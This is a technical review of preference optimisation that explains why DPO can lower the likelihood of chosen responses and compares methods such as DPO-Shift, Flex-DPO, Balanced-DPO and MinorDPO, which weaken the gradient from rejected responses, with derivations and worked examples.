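# Attenuating the gradient from rejected responses in preference optimisation: methods, evidence and trade-offs

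## How DPO pushes rejected responses down, and why chosen responses can fall with them

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes language models on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a human or an AI judge preferred, and training widens the gap between the model's probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because the objective depends only on the gap, it can improve while both probabilities fall, and in practice this often happens. One suspected cause is that DPO keeps pushing down rejected responses that the model was already very unlikely to produce. A family of modified methods weakens, or attenuates, that push.

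Developers still use DPO. OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, goes through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 260,000 preference pairs in that DPO stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a DPO stage in Apertus 1.5, another open model.

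### From comparisons to a loss

DPO starts from a model that can already answer questions to some extent. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produces this model by raising the probability of example answers one token (word or word fragment) at a time. During training, DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of the starting model, called the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Each training example contains a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$.

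The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and for a paragraph of text that sum easily reaches −100 or −200. Changes are easier to read in log units (natural logarithm): a fall of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7, a fall of 5 by about 150. The two quantities that matter for DPO are the log-ratios

$$r^+ = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}, \qquad r^- = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)},$$

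where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. Both are zero at the start. Their difference $r^+ - r^-$ is the *margin*.

The loss comes out of the older method by a change of variables. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first fits a reward function $R(x,y)$ to the comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that people prefer $y^+$ is $\sigma(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-))$, with $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. It then looks for the model that earns the most reward, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the reference model. That problem has a known solution:

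$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, and nobody can compute it. But solve the equation for the reward and it reads $R(x,y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference that Bradley–Terry needs. What remains is a plain classification loss on the language model itself, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training:

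$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(r^+ - r^-)\big).$$

The DPO loss falls steadily as the margin between the chosen and rejected responses grows, and it has no minimum at any finite margin. If a pair always carries the same label, training therefore keeps pushing the two responses further apart.

### One weight on both gradients

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the reference model is frozen, so it drops out when one differentiates. Write $g^+$ for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, and $g^-$ for that of the rejected one. Then

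$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -c\,(g^+ - g^-), \qquad c = \beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(r^+ - r^-)\big).$$

A gradient step therefore raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the same loss weight $c$ multiplying both terms. This weight starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the model already separates well count for less. Rafailov and colleagues thought this weighting important because a version without it could make the model degenerate.

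The weight $c$ shrinks slowly, though. If a pair partway through training has $r^+ = -5$ and $r^- = -20$, with $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 15 and $c = 0.1\,\sigma(-1.5) = 0.0182$, compared with 0.05 at the start. The rejected response is now about 500 million times less likely than under the reference model, yet the push on it still has 36% of its original weight. Reducing $c$ to a hundredth of its starting value would take a margin of about 53 log units.

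Suppose also that the model gives a typical token in $y^-$ a probability of 0.05, measured by the geometric mean. This number does not appear in $c$, so ordinary DPO would apply the same 0.0182 if the mean were 0.5 or 0.0005.

In the same example, the loss has improved from 0.693 to 0.201 even though the chosen response has lost 5 log units, which divides its probability by about 150. A run that had reached $r^+ = +5$ and $r^- = -10$ would have the same margin, loss and $c$, so the objective does not distinguish between the two outcomes.

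Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, called it *likelihood displacement* when training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses. Several groups had already reported this effect. The fall can be large. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured an average fall of 11.90 log units in one small model. Because probabilities sum to one, other responses must become more likely when the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely.

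### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) attributes part of the fall in chosen responses' probability to the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores (logits) into probabilities. In the paper's simplest setting, a linear output layer on fixed features, the model picks output $k$ at a single position with probability $p_k$. A step of size $\eta$ that reduces the log-likelihood of output $y$ lowers the logit of $y$ by $\eta(1-p_y)$ and raises the logit of every other output $k$ by $\eta p_k$, in proportion to the probability that output already has.

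Suppose there are four outputs with probabilities 0.70, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, and we push down the last one with $\eta = 1$. This value is far too large for real training, but it makes the effect visible. The logits change by +0.70, +0.25, +0.04 and −0.99. The third column below shows the probabilities after renormalising. The last column shows the result of pushing down the most likely output instead, starting from the same distribution.

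| Output | Before | After pushing down output 4 | After pushing down output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.794 | 0.582 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.181 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

In the third column, outputs 2 and 3 both lose probability, although neither is being pushed down directly. The top output gains 0.094. The output being pushed down had a probability of only 0.01, so more than nine tenths of that gain comes from outputs 2 and 3. In the last column, the output being pushed down has substantial probability to lose, and all the other outputs gain.

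A little algebra gives the dividing line. To first order in $\eta$, the log-probability of a bystander $k$ changes by $\eta\,(p_k + p_y - \sum_j p_j^2)$, so it falls whenever

$$p_k + p_y < \sum_j p_j^2.$$

The sum of squares is large when the distribution is peaked (0.554 here) and small when it is flat. More of the other outputs can therefore lose probability when the distribution is peaked, and the same is true when $p_y$ is small. Ren and Sutherland describe both trends, and also prove that the output being pushed down always loses probability and that the most likely of the others always gains it. Both conditions are common when ordinary DPO is run on a ready-made dataset, because fine-tuned language models usually have very peaked distributions and often assign low probability to responses written by other models or by people.

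A low probability does not by itself weaken the push on an output, because DPO differentiates the logarithm of the probability, and $\eta(1-p_y)$ tends to the full $\eta$ as $p_y$ goes to zero. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which extends the squeezing effect to reinforcement learning, differentiates the probability itself and so gives the lift on the other logits as proportional to $p_y p_k$. With that extra factor of $p_y$, a push on an output at 0.01 would be a hundredth as strong. DPO has no such factor, only $c$, which depends on the margin. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, locates the squeezing effect in these "easy negatives", where the loss on the pair is already small but the shrinking weight often fails to damp the rejected gradient enough.

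Ren and Sutherland tested whether this happens in real language models, with thousands of outputs and many positions. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from each of two public preference datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked the log-probability of many other responses, including rephrasings of the chosen and rejected answers and random strings of words. All of these lost probability as DPO went on. The greedy response, which takes the model's most likely next token at each position along the chosen response, gained probability. In one run its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the data), faster than that of the chosen response rises during supervised fine-tuning.

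Two variations support the explanation. Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO, which leaves the model more peaked, made the later falls steeper. Including the rejected responses in the supervised stage, so that $y^-$ was already fairly probable when DPO began, made the other responses fall more slowly and the greedy response rise more slowly. The second variation is closer to a causal test because it changes the starting probability of $y^-$, the variable central to the explanation. However, the greedy measurement follows the chosen response's own prefixes, so it shows that the top token at each step gains probability, but not what text the model would generate on its own.

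The account also has a gap, which Ren and Sutherland acknowledge. The four-output example lowers a rejected output without also raising a chosen one. If the chosen and rejected tokens compete at the same position, after the same prefix, the two steps largely cancel for the other tokens. The chosen logit rises by $\eta$, the rejected one falls by $\eta$, and the rest don't change. If output 2 is chosen and output 4 is rejected, the probabilities become (0.492, 0.477, 0.028, 0.003), and the chosen output's probability nearly doubles. In this simple model, squeezing alone can never make a chosen token fall at a position that the two responses share. It can act only after they diverge, where the rejected response has its own prefixes and nothing offsets the downward push. The effect can then reach the chosen response only through the parameters that all positions share.

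*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes the same failure as three effects: the probability of the rejected response drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing responses, and probability disperses onto responses outside the dataset. The paper bases its argument on the derivatives of the loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$. The ratio of the rejected derivative to the chosen one is $-\pi^+/\pi^-$, so the rejected derivative becomes much larger in magnitude than the chosen one as $\pi^-$ falls. For $\beta$ below 1, the rejected derivative goes to infinity and the chosen derivative goes to zero as $\pi^-$ approaches zero.

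Multiplying each derivative by its own probability gives the derivative with respect to log-probability, and the two are then equal in size, since both are $c$. The infinity comes from measuring in probability, where a given change in log-probability is a tiny change when the probability is tiny. It does not mean that the rejected response comes to dominate the update. However, $c$ itself goes to zero, so the pull on the chosen response fades along with the push on the rejected one.

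Their experiments are evidence in their own right. In a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses, the chosen responses first gained probability, then lost it over a long run, while the two responses absent from the data became more likely. The damage was mildest when both responses in a pair started out likely, as they do when the model being trained has written them itself ("on-policy" data). They then used DPO to train Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese–English model, on mathematics problems and had GPT-4 grade the solutions. Before DPO, 32.2% earned full marks; the figure rose to 37.1% with on-policy pairs and fell to 26.8% when both responses came from elsewhere. The 33-billion-parameter version did not follow this pattern. Its score rose from 44.5% to 47.5% with on-policy pairs and to 46.6% with pairs from elsewhere. Improbable rejected responses therefore seem to raise the risk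 that DPO will make a model worse, but that outcome is far from certain.

The two accounts disagree about where the lost probability goes. Yan and colleagues expect it to spread randomly over unseen responses, whereas the squeezing account says it moves to the responses that were already most probable. The greedy-decoding measurement favours the squeezing account, but the two are hard to distinguish in a toy setup with only two unseen responses.

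### Overlap between the two gradients

A second cause needs no improbable output at all. All responses share the same parameters, so a step that lowers one response moves others too, and it moves most those that use the parameters in a similar way. With $g^+$ and $g^-$ again the gradients of the two log-probabilities, one DPO step of learning rate $\eta$ on a single pair changes the parameters by $\eta c\,(g^+ - g^-)$. To first order, the chosen response then changes by

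$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) \approx \eta c\,\big(\lVert g^+\rVert^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle\big),$$

and this is negative exactly when

$$\langle g^+, g^-\rangle > \lVert g^+\rVert^2.$$

The margin meanwhile changes by $\eta c\,\lVert g^+ - g^-\rVert^2$, which is never negative. So the training curve for the margin looks healthy throughout.

The inner product equals $\lVert g^+\rVert\,\lVert g^-\rVert\cos\phi$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients, so the condition is $\cos\phi > \lVert g^+\rVert/\lVert g^-\rVert$. The gradients must therefore point in similar directions, and the rejected gradient must be the longer of the two. For example, if $\lVert g^+\rVert = 1$, $\lVert g^-\rVert = 2$ and $\cos\phi = 0.6$, the inner product is 1.2. In units of $\eta c$, the chosen response changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, the rejected one by 1.2 − 4 = −2.8, and the margin by +2.6.

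The gradient of a rejected response tends to be larger when the response is long, because it is a sum over tokens, and when those tokens are improbable. A token that the model predicts with near certainty contributes almost nothing, since there is hardly any log-probability left to gain, while a token with probability 0.05 contributes nearly as much as a token can. A long, improbable rejected answer paired with a short, fluent chosen one is therefore a bad case, in which the overlap condition and the squeezing effect compound each other.

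The condition also shows how attenuation could stop the chosen response from falling. If the rejected gradient is multiplied by a factor $a$, with $a = 1$ for ordinary DPO, the change in the chosen response becomes $\lVert g^+\rVert^2 - a\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$. In the numerical case, any $a$ below about 0.83 makes this change positive, but the margin grows more slowly, by $2.8a - 0.2$ instead of 2.6. At $a = 0$ the margin shrinks, because raising the chosen response alone raises the rejected one faster.

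This analysis applies to one pair and a small step of plain gradient descent. In real training, each step combines many pairs, and the optimiser rescales each coordinate of the gradient. The inequality is therefore best read as indicating whether a pair tends to raise or lower the probability of its chosen response.

### Similar pairs and lost refusals

Razin and colleagues studied what form such overlap takes in a language model and what effects it can have. Their smallest experiment excluded everything that earlier explanations had blamed. They ran DPO on a single prompt asking whether the model agrees with a statement, with one chosen and one rejected answer of one token each. The chosen token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every case. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens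 that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", probability moved to "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

Here both answers follow the same prefix, the case in which the squeezing account predicts that the chosen token rises. The difference arises because Ren and Sutherland's four-output calculation holds the features fixed and changes only the output layer. Training a full model also changes the hidden state, the internal vector from which the model computes its logits. Each token $z$ has an output vector $W_z$, and its logit is the inner product of $W_z$ with the hidden state. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, which raises the logit of every token whose output vector has a positive inner product with that direction, whether or not the token resembles $y^+$.

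In an invented one-dimensional example, the output vectors for "Yes", "No" and "Never" are +1, −1 and −2, with higher values meaning more agreement. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state by −1 − (−2) = +1, towards agreement. The logits change by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never", which takes their probabilities from 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 to about 0.46, 0.53 and 0.01. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows by a full log unit, which lowers the loss, but "No" becomes less likely and the probability of "Yes" more than quadruples. Real models have thousands of dimensions, and their output vectors train too, which pulls "No" back up. The mechanism is still the one in the theorems of Razin and colleagues. Subtracting two similar vectors cancels what they share and leaves a direction that may have little to do with either.

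For responses of many tokens the hidden states along the way matter as well. The analysis treats those states as if they were free parameters, a common simplification, and leads to a score for each pair, the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES):

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\ \sum_{k'} h^-_{k'}\Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_k h^+_k\Big\rVert^2,$$

where $h^+_k$ and $h^-_{k'}$ are the hidden states at each position of the two responses. It has the same shape as the overlap condition, with summed hidden states standing in for gradients, and one pass of the model over the data is enough to compute it.

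The CHES score predicts displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group separately. In every model, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. The chosen log-probability fell severely after training on high-scoring groups and rose after training on low-scoring ones. The number of differing characters, which earlier work had proposed as the relevant measure of similarity, was not a useful predictor of displacement. High-scoring pairs also tended to have a longer rejected response than chosen response, which is consistent with the requirement that the rejected gradient be the longer one.

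A fall in the likelihood of $y^+$ is not always harmful. Razin and colleagues call the displacement *benign* if the probability moves to answers just as good as $y^+$, and *catastrophic* if it moves to much worse ones. They grant that it may often be benign in general instruction-following, because DPO has worked well there, but they found harmful cases in safety training. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and sampled two answers from each model for every prompt in a set of unsafe ones. They then labelled refusals as preferable and ran DPO. Although the training favoured refusals, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on test prompts were similar.

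The drop occurred because DPO was mostly training the models to prefer one refusal to another. The models already refused most prompts before training, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. This resembles the experiment that trained models to prefer "No" over "Never", but with full-length responses. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised term on the chosen response also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Preference pairs from other sources, with human-labelled responses, caused no displacement.

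This is an extreme case from which to generalise about DPO, because it involves small models, a narrow dataset and an unusually high share of near-identical pairs. But it shows that displacement can produce the opposite of the labelled preference. It also complicates the idea that a rejected response is dangerous when it is improbable, because these refusals came from the model itself and so were fairly likely when training began. On-policy sampling softens squeezing, but here it also filled the data with similar responses. A method that weakens the push only on improbable rejected responses would not affect such a pair at first, and would take effect only after DPO had already made the rejected refusal improbable.

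*Olmo 3* (2025) gives a compatible account of the data, describing high contrast between the two completions as critical for any improvement from DPO. Generating both responses with newer and better models brought no gain over the previous dataset until the team also built contrast into the pairs. The team measured improvement by benchmark scores, and contrast in quality is a less precise notion than distance between hidden states.

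## Weakening the rejected term by the same factor on every pair

The simplest way to attenuate the rejected gradient is to give it the same reduced weight on every pair, regardless of what the two responses contain or how far training has gone. The argument is that the DPO loss itself favours suppressing rejected responses, so every pair needs the correction. Yan and colleagues, who described how DPO declines into merely suppressing rejected responses, proposed as a general remedy that training should slow the rate at which these responses lose likelihood.

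### The case for treating every pair alike

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, regard this bias towards suppression as the root cause of DPO's weaknesses. Like Yan and colleagues, they start from the fact that the chosen derivative is $\pi^-/\pi^+$ times the size of the rejected one. They contrast this with the older method, which trains a separate reward model using a loss whose derivatives with respect to the two rewards are equal and opposite.

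They also derive how a balanced loss would change the updates. Let $w_i$ be the net preference signal for response $i$, summed over the pairs that contain it. Under simplifying assumptions, one pass of DPO changes the response's probability $\pi_i$ in proportion to $\pi_i\,(w_i - \sum_j w_j\pi_j)$. A balanced loss replaces each $w$ with $w\pi$, which concentrates the updates on responses that are already likely under the model.

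Tuan and Wang (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* by examining individual tokens. In their analysis, DPO stops raising the probability of the chosen response once that of the rejected response is near zero, and it tends to lower all probabilities, including those of tokens that both responses share.

These arguments support less than their authors claim. The ratio $\pi^-/\pi^+$ is below 1 only when the chosen response is more probable than the rejected one, so pairing a long chosen answer with a short rejected one can reverse the imbalance. The contrast with the reward model also mixes units, since DPO's two derivatives are equal in size when taken with respect to log-probability. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *AdaDPO*, although they too try to correct the imbalance. Tuan and Wang's result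 for shared tokens assumes that the gradients of the two whole-response probabilities are equal. If the shared token's log-probability gradients are nearly equal instead, they largely cancel, and the token's probability hardly changes.

Ma and colleagues also assume that different responses have nearly orthogonal gradients, which rules out the overlap that can lower a chosen response's probability. In their introduction, they blame the imbalance for making DPO overrate responses outside the data, but a result they prove later suggests that DPO often overrates such responses less than a balanced loss does.

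In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) justify weakening the rejected term by the overlap between similar responses, a reason that does not depend on the imbalance. In one UltraFeedback pair, both answers say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the chosen one adds that he is the protagonist. Yang and colleagues therefore reduce the opposition between the two responses.

### DPO-Shift

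Their method puts a factor $f$ on the rejected log-ratio inside the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(r^+ - f\,r^-)\big), \qquad 0<f<1.$$

Differentiating as before gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}} = -c_f\,(g^+ - f\,g^-), \qquad c_f = \beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(r^+ - f\,r^-)\big),$$

so $f$ is the attenuation factor $a$, and the rejected gradient always has $f$ times the weight of the chosen one.

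A rearrangement makes the effect easier to see:

$$r^+ - f\,r^- = f\,(r^+ - r^-) + (1-f)\,r^+.$$

DPO-Shift therefore gives the ordinary margin slightly less weight and adds a small direct reward for the likelihood of the chosen response. As a result, the two earlier outcomes with the same margin of 15 no longer have the same loss. With $f = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.241 for the outcome with $r^+ = -5$ and only slightly lower, 0.220, for the better outcome with $r^+ = +5$.

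The same rearrangement may explain why training can fail when $f$ is above 1. At $f = 1.05$ the extra term becomes $-0.05\,r^+$, so the model can keep lowering the loss by making both responses less likely. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B with this value, the model soon produced unreadable text.

They either hold $f$ fixed or change it linearly over the $T$ steps of training. The increasing schedule is

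$$f_t = \lambda_{\min} + \frac{t}{T}\,(1-\lambda_{\min}),$$

which attenuates most at the start and finishes as ordinary DPO. The decreasing schedule runs from 1 down to $\lambda_{\min}$. It seems the better match for a problem that grows as rejected responses become improbable, since it attenuates most at the end. Yang and colleagues report that a decrease from 1 to 0.75 balanced chosen likelihood and separation better than a fixed 0.75. But the average factor over that schedule is 0.875, so it also attenuates less overall. Their general advice is to stay close to 1, and they single out 0.9 and 0.95 as values that raise chosen probabilities at almost no cost in margin.

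### The trade-off theorem

This advice comes from a theorem that compares one training step of DPO-Shift with one step of DPO from the same parameters. The theorem tracks two quantities: the average log-probability of the chosen responses, and a smoothed version of reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Up to positive constants, the differences between the two methods after the step are

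$$\text{chosen: } (1-f)\,\mathbb{E}\,\langle g^+, g^-\rangle, \qquad \text{margin: } (1-f)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \lVert g^-\rVert^2\big].$$

The proof subtracts the chosen response's change under DPO, where $f = 1$, from its change under attenuation, $\lVert g^+\rVert^2 - f\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$, which leaves $(1-f)\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$. The margin changes by the inner product of the same step with $g^+ - g^-$, and the same subtraction gives the second expression. In the earlier example of two overlapping gradients, a factor of 0.9 changes the chosen response's movement from −0.20 to −0.08 and the margin's from 2.60 to 2.32. The chosen response still falls because, for this pair, it rises only when the factor is below 0.83.

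Whether there is a trade-off depends on the data. Yang and colleagues computed both expressions for a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3-8B on the test pairs of UltraFeedback. The expression for the chosen response was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and the one for the margin was negative for 81.7%. These figures imply that, compared with DPO, attenuation improves the chosen likelihood but worsens the margin on only about 53% of pairs. On about 18% it improves both, because the inner product exceeds $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$. On the remaining 29% or so the inner product is negative, and attenuation makes both worse.

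The averages support the trade-off that the theorem describes, but with the same weight on both expressions, the margin loses about 4.4 log units for every log unit that the chosen response gains. Most of that loss occurs because the rejected response's likelihood falls less, which is the purpose of the method.

The theorem has the same limits as the overlap condition, and it also assumes that both methods have the same loss weight. This assumption holds exactly at the first step, when $r^- = 0$, but fails once the rejected response's probability has changed. The trained models nevertheless behaved as predicted. As Yang and colleagues raised the fixed factor from 0.5 to 0.95, chosen log-probabilities fell and reward accuracy rose. Even $f = 0.99$ visibly raised chosen probabilities and left reward accuracy almost unchanged, probably because a slight bias against both responses' probabilities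 falling together can add up over many steps.

### The loss weight also changes

Because $f$ sits inside the sigmoid, it changes the weight common to both gradients as well as the ratio between them. In the running example, where $r^+ = -5$, $r^- = -20$ and $\beta = 0.1$, setting $f = 0.9$ reduces the effective margin from 15 to $-5 + 18 = 13$. The chosen gradient has weight $0.1\,\sigma(-1.3) = 0.0214$, and the rejected gradient has weight $0.9 \times 0.0214 = 0.0193$. Both are larger than the 0.0182 that ordinary DPO gives each gradient.

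| $f$ | Effective margin | Chosen weight | Rejected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 15 | 0.0182 | 0.0182 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 0.0214 | 0.0193 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.0289 | 0.0202 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.0378 | 0.0189 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.0475 | 0.0143 |

At this point in training, the method weakens the push on the rejected response only relative to the push on the chosen one. As $f$ decreases from 1, the absolute push on the rejected response grows until $f$ reaches about 0.7, and it drops below its DPO value only when $f$ is under about 0.46. At the first step the push does fall, from 0.05 to 0.045 for $f = 0.9$. It grows later because a smaller effective margin increases the pair's weight in the gradient.

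Mouiche and Bahi describe the same side effect in their gated loss and count it as a benefit, because the chosen response keeps its learning signal for longer. That is reasonable if the aim is to support the chosen response, but not if it is to stop pushing down improbable text. Keeping the ordinary weight $c$ and scaling only the rejected gradient would instead give weights of 0.0182 for the chosen response and 0.0164 for the rejected one.

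### Separate strengths for the two responses

Yan and colleagues arrived at the same loss by a different route. Their *Flex-DPO* replaces $\beta$ with two constants:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Flex}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta^+ r^+ - \beta^- r^-\big).$$

Setting $\beta^+ = \beta$ and $\beta^- = f\beta$ gives exactly DPO-Shift with a fixed factor. The paper also notes that the gradient on the rejected response first rises and then falls as $\beta^-$ increases, which is the pattern in the table above when read from bottom to top.

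One paper fixed $\beta^+$ at 0.1 and lowered $\beta^-$ on a task of writing Chinese poems, scored by rules for the number of lines, rhyme and tone. Quality peaked at about $\beta^- = 0.08$, or 0.8 times $\beta^+$, and then declined. The paper conjectures that a very small $\beta^-$ makes DPO behave like supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, which harms generalisation. The comparison to supervised fine-tuning is consistent with the loss, since only the chosen term remains at $\beta^- = 0$.

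The gains in mathematics were small. With $\beta^- = 0.08$, the share of solutions from the 33-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model that earned full marks rose from 29.9% to 30.1% on one test set (about four more problems out of 2,000) and from 80.2% to 81.2% on another (about eleven more out of 1,072). Yan and colleagues also report an improvement over DPO in mathematics at $\beta^- = 0.01$, a factor of only 0.1, so the useful range appears to depend heavily on the task.

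The DPO-Shift results vary too. Yang and colleagues scored their models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions whose answers a judge model marks out of 10. Llama 3-8B scored 6.51 after DPO, 6.74 with $f = 0.9$ and 6.44 with $f = 0.95$. Qwen 2-7B scored 6.88 after DPO. No fixed factor beat that, though 0.95 matched it, and the schedule that increased from 0.95 reached 7.04. At 0.5, both models scored near 6.1, clearly worse than with DPO. These results are therefore better evidence against strong attenuation than for any particular mild value. The 0.3 difference between Llama's scores at 0.9 and 0.95 suggests that much of the other variation is noise.

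### Balanced-DPO

Ma and colleagues apply the same formula to every pair, but its value varies between pairs. Equalising the loss's derivatives with respect to the chosen and rejected probabilities would require multiplying the chosen term by $\pi^+/\pi^-$. For whole responses this ratio is often enormous. A gap of 50 log units makes it about $5\times10^{21}$. They therefore tried a clipped, logarithmic version, with a stop-gradient term that left the value of the loss unchanged. In a toy task with 20 prompts and 20 responses, the variant that balanced in both directions reached a reward of 5.40, against 4.28 for DPO. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, training with the same variant was unstable and gave slightly worse scores than DPO.

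Their final method, *Balanced-DPO*, splits a total weight of 1 between the two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\lambda\, r^+ - \beta(1-\lambda)\, r^-\big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\log\pi^-}{\log\pi^+ + \log\pi^-}.$$

Chen and colleagues describe the factor in Balanced-DPO as a global one that balances the average gradients in a batch, but the published formula uses only the two log-probabilities of each pair. The rejected term has $(1-\lambda)/\lambda = \log\pi^+/\log\pi^-$ times the weight of the chosen one. If the log-probabilities are −100 for the chosen response and −200 for the rejected one, this ratio is 0.5. If the two values are swapped, the ratio is 2, and Balanced-DPO gives the rejected term more relative weight than DPO, which weights the two terms equally.

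Length strongly affects the relative weight because these log-probabilities are sums over tokens. A rejected answer twice as long as the chosen one receives half the relative weight even if the model assigns every token the same probability. This helps with long rejected answers, whose gradients tend to be large, but the reduction has little to do with how improbable their wording is.

Ma and colleagues trained the Llama model on SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and safety, and scored its answers with separately trained models. Helpfulness rose from −0.69 with DPO to 0.78 with Balanced-DPO, and harmfulness fell from −1.94 to −4.13. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, harmfulness fell from −2.98 to −3.81, but helpfulness barely changed. These effects are larger than those of Flex-DPO. However, when the two responses are equally probable, $\lambda$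 is one half, and Balanced-DPO becomes ordinary DPO with half the $\beta$. Each table has only one DPO baseline, so part of the gain could come from the lower $\beta$.

### Informative rejections

Using the same factor on every pair weakens the gradient from useful rejected responses along with useless ones. Suppose one rejected response is a fluent solution with a sign error that the model often makes, and another is a garbled answer that it would never write. The model can learn much from the first and almost nothing from the second, yet a fixed $f$ weakens both gradients equally. The gate that Mouiche and Bahi propose, by contrast, barely weakens the gradient from responses that are still plausible under the model. Yang and colleagues recognise the limitation of a fixed factor and suggest a separate one for each pair, below 1 where the gradients overlap and above 1 where they oppose each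 other, but they leave this for future work because it needs extra implementation.

The argument for a constant factor is that it is simple and predictable. It takes one multiplication and no extra pass through the model. The ratio between the two weights is the same for every pair at every step, so a developer knows in advance how far the method departs from DPO and has only one number to tune. The results are less predictable, since the best value differed between tasks and between models. Still, at $f = 0.9$ an informative rejection loses at most a tenth of its weight at the first step, and by the middle of training both it and the garbled answer may receive a stronger push than under DPO.

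## Attenuating once a response has moved far enough from the reference model

A constant factor ignores how much probability a rejected response has already lost. The log-ratio $r^-$ measures that loss directly, and several methods use it to determine when to stop lowering the response's probability. The premise is that once the model is clearly less likely to give a rejected response than it was before training, lowering the probability further brings little benefit but still has side effects. The methods differ in how large the drop must be, and the crudest stops as soon as the rejected response falls below its reference probability.

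### MinorDPO

In *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) observe that $\beta$ penalises distance from the reference model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, but restrains only the margin in DPO. Both log-ratios fell in their DPO runs, and fell further when $\beta$ was small. At learning rates between $5\times10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, some models began to repeat tokens or print stray symbols. Xie and colleagues blame this on too much pressure against rejected responses, and add that a rejected answer is not necessarily wrong.

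Their loss, *MinorDPO*, keeps the rejected log-ratio only while it is positive:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Minor}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta r^+ - \beta\max(0,\,r^-)\big).$$

The attenuation factor is therefore 1 when $r^- > 0$ and 0 when $r^- < 0$. In the running example, with $r^+ = -5$, $r^- = -20$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the rejected term vanishes and the chosen gradient has weight $0.1\,\sigma(0.5) = 0.0622$. This is more than three times the weight under ordinary DPO, 0.0182, and higher than the 0.05 at the start of training, because the loss now depends only on the chosen response, which has become less likely.

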